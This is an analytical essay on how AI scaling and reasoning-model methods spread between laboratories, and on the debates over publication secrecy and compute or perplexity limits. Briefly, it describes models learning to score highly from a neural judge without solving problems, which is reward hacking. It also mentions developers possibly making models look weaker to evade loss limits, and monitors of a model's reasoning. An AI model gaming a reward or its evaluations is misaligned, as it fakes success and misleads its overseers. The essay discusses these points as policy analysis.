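Some details could have decided whether a rival saw the effect at all. PPO, an older and better-known algorithm, needs a second network about as large as the model to estimate how well an attempt will turn out. On one mathematics test, PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's algorithm when one of PPO's hyperparameters was left at the default in most open-source versions, and nearly as well after that hyperparameter was tuned. A team that used the default might have concluded that reinforcement learning was disappointing. Guo and colleagues also avoided using neural networks to judge answers when training R1-Zero,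 because a model can learn to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

### R1's results and its debt to o1

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and came close on competitive programming, but it scored lower on factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
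| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The reinforcement learning and data preparation took 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $294,000. That figure excludes the base model, salaries and earlier experiments. Still, a laboratory that already had a strong base model could have tried this on little more than a hunch, with much less confidence than a company would need for a $100 million run. DeepSeek first tested the approach on a model with 30 billion parameters, and the promising results gave it the confidence to scale up.

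Guo and colleagues credited o1 with being the first model to improve by lengthening its chain of thought. They wrote that how to do this effectively "remains an open question for the research community", and that none of the published approaches had matched o1's general reasoning. On their account, o1 showed that this could be done and set the standard to aim for. They cited their own earlier work for the method, the algorithm behind R1, which DeepSeek researchers had published in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

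### Copying the reasoning instead of the method

DeepSeek published R1's recipe and weights together, and users could read the model's full chains of thought. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of the recipe, because a developer with access to the reasoning may not need to repeat the training that produced it. DeepSeek itself fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples curated with R1. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly.

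Muennighoff and colleagues, at Stanford and other American institutions, published their s1 paper within two weeks of R1 and did not use R1's method. They gathered 59,029 questions, collected chains of thought from a Google Gemini model that displayed its reasoning, and selected only 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, above the 44.6% of o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September. The full o1 still scored much higher.

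Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that the Qwen model had already learned to reason during its original training, and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. If so, the expensive part of a reasoning model is the base model, and OpenAI was right to worry about what rivals could learn from o1's chains of thought. But hiding them protected OpenAI only until a competitor showed similar ones, which Google did within about three months.

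The group also presented s1 as the first open reproduction of o1's curve of accuracy against thinking time. They controlled thinking time by appending the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop, or by cutting it off early. Appending "Wait" raised the score from 50% to 57%, which is two more problems out of 30. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that most or all of the curve came from cutting the model off. Interrupting a model easily lowers its accuracy, which produces a graph that slopes upwards like OpenAI's. A group could therefore reproduce the plot without reproducing what made o1 valuable.

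R1 made this kind of work easier. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 group soon replaced its Gemini examples with R1's and got a better model.

### Meta's curves for reinforcement learning

OpenAI's training plot implied that reinforcement learning has a scaling law, but outsiders had no formula for planning a run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) provided one 13 months later. The study, from Meta, used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, almost three times as many as DeepSeek had used for R1, and its chips were faster.

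The formula describes an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting level, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The team combined existing methods into a recipe called ScaleRL, fitted the curve to the early part of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and found that the rest of the run closely followed the curve.

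The most important finding for rivals is that different methods have different ceilings. Suppose two methods both start at 20% and have B = 1. One has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain after 1 unit of compute, and the other has a ceiling of 70% and makes half its gain after 4 units. The method with the lower ceiling leads 35% to 30% after 1 unit but trails 48% to 60% after 16. A laboratory that compared the two only in small runs would choose the method that does worse with more compute.

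A rival could trust the Kaplan paper's trend without knowing OpenAI's exact design. But with reinforcement learning, whether more compute will keep helping depends partly on the training recipe. OpenAI's plot showed that one undisclosed recipe had not reached its ceiling, which is weaker evidence for a lab using a different one.

The forecasts also cover a smaller range of compute than OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss, which spanned a factor of 10,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested Meta's formula alongside a simpler one, in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Both formulas fitted past results almost perfectly. Their predictions for up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

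### Whether the plots were enough

The timing of rival models suggests that the announcement of o1 mattered. Pachocki wrote that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that convinced it reasoning models would scale. For more than a year after that, no rival released anything comparable. Then DeepSeek previewed a version of R1 in November 2024, about ten weeks after the o1 announcement, and Alibaba, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot all had reasoning models out by the end of January 2025.

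But ten weeks is suspiciously short. A company that first heard of the idea in September would have had to choose a method, build the software, collect problems and train a model by November. DeepSeek had more likely made substantial progress already. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo as a long-standing goal of many leading laboratories. Rumours about OpenAI's own project had also circulated since November 2023, so part of the insight had spread long before OpenAI published the plots.

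The reasoning models may also have appeared at about the same time because they all depended on strong base models, which several companies obtained in 2024. Guo and colleagues argue that a strong base model already has much of the potential for reasoning, and that reinforcement learning brings it out. If so, the reasoning models could have appeared together even without an announcement from OpenAI.

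Rivals could have learned from o1 by asking it questions and training on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with its models. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it trained V3 on included answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added synthetic data in the last phase of that training. Rivals could not copy o1's chains of thought because OpenAI hid them, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no examples of reasoning. Copied answers could have improved the base model, but they don't explain how DeepSeek found the method.

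Staff can also take a method with them when they change employers. In June 2025, a few months before publishing its scaling study, Meta hired Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1. But R1's recipe had been public since January, and there is no sign that DeepSeek depended on anyone from OpenAI.

On balance, the case shows that a well-prepared laboratory did not need OpenAI to publish its method. DeepSeek had a strong base model, a suitable algorithm and capable engineers, and it worked out the rest within months. This supports Wiener's view that know-how is hard to keep exclusive. The case is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek needed the plots, because it may have been convinced already. The plots probably helped most by singling out one approach among several and by persuading managers to give it more people and chips, much as GPT-3 had spurred DeepMind's language-model project. They were not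 enough for less prepared groups, many of which spent the autumn of 2024 on methods that did not work.

### What laboratories publish now

Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla recipe in 2022 but later became more guarded about publishing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish.

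OpenAI still publishes striking results without the methods behind them. *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, describes how much the company's researchers rely on AI agents that write code and run experiments. By mid-August the agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. These figures measure effort and don't show how much faster research became. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours required a person to step in.

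The company wants the public to know how quickly AI is speeding up AI research, and thinks the law should require such disclosures. It also intends to protect proprietary information. Rivals therefore learn that a leading laboratory finds it worthwhile to spend heavily on research agents, but get almost no help in building them.

Pachocki's essay, published the same day, is even closer to the hypothetical one-sentence document. He wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that AI progress could continue at its current speed until AI systems improve themselves, but he did not describe the results. He was arguing for caution, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the essay as a call for the industry to slow down. A competitor who trusts him could just as well take it as a reason to speed up.

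DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI even though OpenAI kept its methods secret, and anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models. V3 passed GPT-4's MMLU score 21 months after GPT-4's release, and R1 matched o1 in mathematics a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1. But R1 came about a year and a half after the OpenAI results that first convinced Pachocki and his colleagues.

### Cottier's forecast of secrecy

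In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models would be more closed, on average, in every following year than they were then. He expected them to care more about protecting their lead and their intellectual property as models became more capable and expensive. But he also thought secrecy might make it harder for them to hire, because researchers like to publish details that make their results credible and earn them prestige.

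Cottier was right about training recipes. Nearly all the developers in his case studies had published their hyperparameters, but only months after his forecast, OpenAI would not even disclose how many parameters GPT-4 has. Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their best models either. Cottier had given 65% odds that Google would publish fewer of its best models. OpenAI and Google have released the weights of some smaller models, but not of their strongest ones.

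The forecast is less accurate about results. OpenAI's figures on research agents, and the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026, are the kind of evidence that OpenAI reportedly kept private for half a year in 2019. The leading laboratories now closely guard their methods but are fairly willing to show that their approach works. They have commercial reasons for this, since customers and investors want to see results and don't need technical details such as the learning rate.

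Cottier also thought it 70% likely that, over the following five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately share its work. DeepSeek fitted that description in January 2025, when it released R1's weights and explained how it had trained the model. Cottier had suggested Meta as a candidate, and DeepSeek did not yet exist when he made the forecast.

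## Arguments over whether the scaling results should have been published

The leading laboratories now guard their methods and publicise their results. Some critics think OpenAI should have done the opposite in 2020, because they consider the news that scaling works more dangerous than any list of settings. None of them sets out the whole argument step by step, but it needs five premises:

1. Few people with money to spend believed in scaling.
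2. OpenAI's publications spread the belief.
3. Nobody else would have spread it soon afterwards.
4. The resulting acceleration did more harm than good.
5. OpenAI could have kept the results secret.

If each premise is 80% likely, independently of the others, the whole argument has only about a 33% chance of holding. But the premises are matters of degree and affect one another. For example, if few people believed in scaling, other laboratories were less likely to publish the same results soon.

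### Who thought the papers were dangerous

In 2020, OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper but, as a precaution, kept the weights private and let outsiders use the model only through an API. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes arrangements of this kind, which let people use a system while its developer controls what they do with it.

Cottier quotes Shevlane's explanation of OpenAI's choice. Training cost so much that the models were the hardest thing for bad actors to recreate, while the papers supposedly contained no truly new insight. Some risk-conscious researchers thought the GPT-3 paper was the risky part. Together with OpenAI's other papers that year, it showed many onlookers what a large amount of compute and data could do. These researchers feared that this would speed up progress towards advanced AI and leave the world less time to prepare. The passage does not name them, so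 it is hard to tell how common their view was. Cottier himself found it plausible that OpenAI had published earlier than it needed to.

*Just Pivot to AI*, a post written after ChatGPT's success, is much harsher. It argues that while the scaling hypothesis was still a secret, doing anything that might convince more people of it was "extremely risky, and imo very unethical". This criticism applies to any impressive AI project that could have convinced people, not only to OpenAI's papers. The writer rejects the excuse that the secret seemed obvious or that OpenAI was going to convince everyone anyway, because until recently there had been some hope of OpenAI becoming less reckless. The writer had firmly opposed working on AI at all, but once ChatGPT had revealed the secret, began to favour projects that might steer AI in a good direction.

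### Scarce belief and what spread it

*Just Pivot to AI* calls the scaling hypothesis a "Thielian secret", after the investor Peter Thiel, who uses "secret" to mean an important truth that few people accept. The evidence was already public, so the hypothesis stayed a secret only because other people didn't believe it. This weakens the critics' case, because if companies had ignored Baidu's curves for two years, they could just as easily have ignored OpenAI's, which makes it less likely that one more paper would do much harm.

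A critic can reply that evidence accumulates, and that one more paper may be enough to convince a manager that a large run is worth its price. GPT-3 also differed from a curve as evidence because people could see what it did, and it seems to have influenced DeepMind more than the Kaplan paper did. The criticism of publishing therefore applies more to GPT-3 than to the scaling laws.

*Just Pivot to AI* blames ChatGPT, which came later still. It says Meta's AI researchers were not convinced until then that scaled-up versions of existing methods might lead beyond human intelligence. If so, the secret lasted almost three years after the Kaplan paper, until a product revealed it. The post also counts DeepMind among the late doubters, which is only partly right, since DeepMind had trained Gopher in 2020.

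### EleutherAI's 99 per cent

The belief that the danger lay in the news that scaling works can also support more openness. While EleutherAI was still building its copy of GPT-3, critics asked whether volunteers should release such a model to everyone. EleutherAI answered that the GPT-3 paper did more than 99% of the damage when it appeared, because it showed how simple such a model is to build. Connor Leahy, one of the group's founders, likewise argued that the danger of large language models lies in the knowledge that they are possible and that "scaling laws are true". On this view, withholding the weights would protect very little, while releasing them would let researchers with little money study how such models work and fail.

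The 99% figure is a guess, and EleutherAI's evidence for it is mixed. The group listed six large models to show that well-funded organisations were acquiring the technology. Two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before GPT-3, so the GPT-3 paper can't have prompted them. The group also argued that if random volunteers with donated chips could build such a model, just about anyone could. But EleutherAI's finished model used less than a third of GPT-3's compute and performed much worse. The argument is stronger for rich companies, which did build comparable models. It is weakest for people who already believed in scaling but could not afford a training run, because the weights were much more useful to them than the news that scaling works.

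EleutherAI wrote that it would withhold a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. It was comfortable releasing a copy of GPT-3 because GPT-3 had already existed for some time without a catastrophe.

In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that made non-disclosure its default. It would publish its models only case by case, while EleutherAI continued to work in the open. The two policies are compatible, because EleutherAI was copying something whose central insight was already public, whereas Conjecture hoped to discover things nobody else knew, and Leahy says the danger lies in new insights. Conjecture explained that non-disclosure by default forces it to consider the long-term effects of each piece of research while it can still decide against publishing, rather than try to limit the damage afterwards.

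Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues make the same point in general terms in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. A laboratory can delay publication but can't reverse it, and trying to hide a published result may draw more attention to it. This favours waiting when the consequences are very uncertain.

### Whether someone else would have done it

OpenAI's defenders can argue that the results would have come out anyway. Baidu and Rosenfeld had published much of the general pattern, and Cottier guessed that another developer would have found the scaling laws or built a model like GPT-3 about six months later. henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened, but doubts that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on training language models or wanted to. His doubt goes too far, given Google's Meena and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, although both were smaller investments than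 GPT-3.

The same dispute has arisen over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI as safety research, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). One of his arguments was that RLHF mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. A commenter replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

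Christiano thought such claims overstated the effect of single events. He wrote that the sources of variation in AI investment add up to 100%, not 100,000%. He thought he and the commenter had a lasting difference in outlook, because he expected fundamentals to decide how a technology develops, while the commenter saw a larger role for chance. The commenter pointed to the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT as a sign that the boom was not inevitable. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved considerably during that time.

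Christiano's warning about over-crediting is sensible, but the effects of individual causes can add up to more than 100% when the causes need each other. In the invented example of the company that receives both a sentence and a manual, the two together are worth $710 million. Removing the sentence loses all of that and removing the manual loses $360 million, so the two losses add up to about 150% of the total. Scaling laws, GPT-3 and ChatGPT may each have been necessary for much of the later investment, but none of them can have been necessary for more than all of it.

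Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the excuse that others would soon do the same work. It argues that the downsides of advancing AI capabilities are much larger than they appear, and that an argument for doing so has to be more than plausible. This burden of proof matters because any laboratory can use the excuse. If every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, they will all have predicted correctly without checking whether publication was inevitable.

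### Whether the acceleration did harm

The critics Shevlane reported worried about time, while Wasil and colleagues worry as much about the number of competitors. If 20 laboratories are within three months of the leader, each feels pressure to skimp on safety, and the least careful has a fair chance of winning the race. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of organisations able to develop powerful language models. This is an argument against publishing training recipes as well as insights, because a recipe that cuts costs lets in developers who could not otherwise afford to compete.

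The value of a delay depends partly on how much time one expects to have. In August 2020, Gwern argued online with someone who thought OpenAI's conviction had put it at most a handful of years ahead. Gwern answered that many people's forecasts for general AI had become so short that a handful of years was a large fraction of the time left. His opponent accepted this but doubted that the gap was long enough to matter much for safety research, and said he would rather OpenAI reached general AI in 2024 than someone else in 2026. Someone who trusts the leader more than its followers may therefore want the leader to scale up faster but not publish its results, since publication helps the followers.

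Wasil and colleagues concede that secrecy could delay the benefits of AI, but they expect the delay to be small and consider the extra time for safety research an advantage. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon and thinks the risks are remote will disagree, even if both sides agree on the facts about diffusion.

### The overhang defence

Another defence holds that slowing progress now only makes it faster later. A commenter in the 2020 discussion argued that if developers spend as much as they can on compute today, fewer surprises remain for the future. Christiano made the argument more carefully in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, writing that if people underestimate AI for longer, progress will be slower now but more abrupt once they realise their mistake. Similarly, he argued that anyone who slows scaling should expect it to speed up later, starting from a lower level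 of spending. He thought these effects would probably cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

In a hypothetical example, developers who start now increase their largest training run tenfold every two years. If instead nobody believes in scaling for three years, chips are cheaper and investors have money ready when developers start, so they increase their training runs faster until they reach the limit of what they can afford.

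| Size of the largest run | Developers start now | Developers start three years late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 0 | Year 3 |
| 10 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
| 100 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| 1,000 | Year 6 | Year 6½ |

The delay shrinks from three years to six months. The climb also takes three and a half years instead of six, so regulators and safety researchers have less time with each generation of models before the next arrives.

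However, the late starters still reach the largest run six months later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time. Whether it does depends on what safety researchers need. Some of their work requires access to large models, as EleutherAI stressed, so it can't start until such models exist. Work on theory, laws and institutions benefits more from extra years of any kind.

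The table also assumes that chips and money accumulate whether or not anyone believes in scaling. Chip prices probably would have kept falling for a while, since gamers and other customers also pay for better chips. But companies have built their largest data centres because they expect bigger models to pay off. Without that belief, there would have been fewer specialised chips available for the jump, and the catch-up would have been slower than in the table.

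In the 2020 discussion, someone raised a more basic objection by asking what happens if developers reach general AI during the speed-up. Smoother progress later does not help if the dangerous system arrives first. Conjecture also rejects the idea that developers should extract as many capabilities as possible from existing systems to avoid surprises.

The overhang defence and the critics' complaint both depend on how much the scaling papers sped up rivals' work, which was probably not much. If publication brought that work forward by about six months, as Cottier estimated for DeepMind and Google, then staying silent would have created only about six months of overhang. The defence is important only if OpenAI's silence could have delayed scaling by years, and in that case the critics' complaint would be stronger too.

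### Whether OpenAI could have kept quiet

OpenAI reportedly held back the scaling laws for about six months. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that GPT-3 had also existed for a long time before its paper came out, but said the months of delay to that paper "doesn't really count". The wait was nerve-racking because it would have been very damaging if someone else had published first.

Researchers want credit, and their employers want to attract researchers. *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of Cottier's study, finds that the incentive to publish training details was still strong even at the leading laboratories. To reduce the fear of losing credit, Wasil and colleagues propose private, time-stamped repositories where a laboratory could deposit a finding and later prove that it was first. They also recommend that a board with members from the safety and security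 teams review risky publications. Neither measure would have removed OpenAI's commercial reasons for showing people GPT-3.

Information also leaks. Cottier thinks a single developer who wants to slow diffusion does best to hide even the existence of a model, but that rumours still travel between laboratories. Karen Hao's February 2020 article seems to describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it. Anthropic had an unreleased version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, and one commentator later estimated a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. That is speculation, but it illustrates how a laboratory can reveal that a product works without releasing it.

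A result is harder to keep secret when more laboratories can discover it. If ten laboratories find the same result and each has a 10% chance of deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. In 2020 probably only one laboratory had the whole result, so secrecy was easier then than it would be now.

henryaj compares the scaling laws to the nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction could power a bomb, withheld his findings and urged his colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build the weapon only when he believed that Germany was working on one. henryaj thinks the people who discovered scaling should have tried Szilard's first plan before moving on to his second. But Szilard's first plan did not work for long. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris turned down his request and published measurements suggesting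 that a chain reaction was possible.

Temporary secrecy can still be useful. DeepMind hid Gopher for a year, and OpenAI could probably have kept both the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper private for another six months or so. It could not have kept GPT-3's abilities secret while selling access to the model. A company that needs customers and investors can hold back a paper much more easily than a product, and the product seems to have persuaded more people that scaling works.

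### What the researchers themselves have said

Others have condemned the decision to publish, but none of the researchers behind the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers appears to have said publicly that it was a mistake, nor does Gwern. In later notes on his own writing, Gwern corrects some forecasts but expresses no remorse about having explained scaling to a wider audience.

Some of those involved have instead described the work as safety research. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei said that OpenAI scaled its models up because the smaller ones were not clever enough for RLHF to work on them. His colleague Chris Olah added, and Amodei agreed, that Amodei's safety team did the scaling work partly because it thought that forecasting AI trends would make others take the team, and safety, seriously. One listener remarked that this might be the most dramatic example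 ever of a forecast affecting the outcome it predicted.

Olah's account suggests that publication was meant to make outsiders take a danger seriously, which a forecast can't do if they never see it. But good intentions don't settle whether publication did harm, and people who later founded a company based on scaling have reason to remember their motives favorably.

### Publication as a warning

The public and governments can't prepare for something that only a few companies know about, but the Kaplan paper probably didn't warn many of them. It was a technical paper about loss, and little in it would have alarmed a legislator. Most politicians and voters noticed language models only after ChatGPT. In 2020 the paper mainly warned researchers and people already worried about AI, and rival laboratories could read it too.

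OpenAI's loss figures of November 2026 are a better example. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, which is seven times as fast. Outsiders could not have measured this without OpenAI's data.

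Competitors can also learn something valuable from the same figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A rival might have concluded that the first stage had little left to give. OpenAI's graph shows that this stage has become very productive again but doesn't explain how, so the insight it offers rivals is almost purely strategic. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly due to a flaw in the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

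A laboratory could instead show its evidence to trusted outsiders and let them publish the conclusions. Anthropic did this with METR, which studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR state its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, even though much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

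Anthropic also accepts that the public needs to know more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its compute. These figures serve as a warning about the pace of development and reveal little about how to train a model, although rivals can still learn from them what the company considers worth funding.

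Whether a figure is safe to publish can change quickly. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, suspected that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic hid the numbers in early November because it considered them too useful to competitors, then published a loss curve in December, after OpenAI had released its own.

### Compute limits and perplexity limits

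Scaling laws can also help people set limits. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times as much as GPT-3's. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Lawmakers could use compute as a warning sign because public research had shown that models trained with more of it are generally more capable. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, so regulators can get notice before there is a finished model to test.

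These thresholds become less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after two years a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model would be just as capable but fall below California's threshold. Published recipes make this worse by spreading the more efficient methods.

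A limit on loss would not have this problem, because a better training method lowers the loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not claim to know what they will be. He proposes that before crossing the first of his common limits, developers should achieve, for example, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A week after he published the idea, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

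Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. It argued that common rules are necessary because careful laboratories otherwise fall behind, and said that pausing its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

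Loss per token is not directly comparable between companies that split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so the second model looks much better even though it isn't. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that this adjustment would be easy.

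Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z because it gives that letter a probability of zero. Its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test. Auditors would catch a trick this crude, but a company might find subtler ways to make its model look weaker, and it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

Kaplan replied to OpenAI's proposal on 4 December. He shares the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but writes that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks, which a complete system for pacing AI development would need to address. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of the problems Anthropic raised. A limit on the first stage of training would encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems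 of its own, and they could use the wait to invent better training methods. Lorica adds that loss can miss differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

Regulators can't predict what a model will be able to do from even an honest, well-adjusted figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. In 2020, investors couldn't predict a model's abilities from the scaling laws either.

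Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, as a baseline that developers could improve and combine with other measures. They worry most about the overhang. If laboratories keep inventing better methods that they are not allowed to use in full, a thief or a company that breaks the agreement could put them all to full use at once. Under such a limit, keeping training methods secret would matter more than it does today.

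All this may only partly justify what OpenAI published in 2020. Nobody was then proposing limits based on loss, and a company could have kept its scaling curves private until regulators or competitors were ready to use them. But years of open research on scaling laws are why laboratories and their critics now trust loss enough to argue over it.

### Calls to restrict training methods

In its stated policy, Anthropic has come closer than any other leading laboratory to accepting the critics' argument. According to Wasil and colleagues, the company wrote in 2023 that it rarely publishes research on AI capabilities because it does not want to speed up AI progress. They also cite an interview with Time in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing its findings openly. Such policies are also good for business, so it is hard to know how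 much of the restraint comes from concern about safety.

Some people now want the law to restrict publication, mostly of training methods, since hardly anyone with a large budget still needs persuading that scaling works. In an online discussion of AI 2040, a scenario for managing AI that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo helped write, one participant called for penalties on spreading new training methods and for limiting advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances. The participant cited American restrictions on military radar and nuclear weapons as proof that such rules can last, and argued that limits on giant data centres would not be enough, because someone might publish a method so efficient that it produces a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes has made the related argument that once researchers know the right new approach, tens of thousands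 of groups around the world will be able to use it.

Another participant objected that about 90% of progress in training methods works only at large scale, which would make data centres the right thing to control. The MIT group's results on the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule support the general idea. However, they concern methods from the past decade, and Byrnes is worried about a method that nobody has found yet.

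AI 2040 proposes that participating countries let one another see all their AI research and agree on what to ban. A company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to race for it. Methods would still spread under the plan, but it aims to steer developers towards bigger training runs and towards methods that are hard to copy, such as large libraries of training tasks. Kokotajlo saw some benefit in restricting what researchers may tell each other, but feared this would leave the public less able to judge the risks. Another objection was that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.
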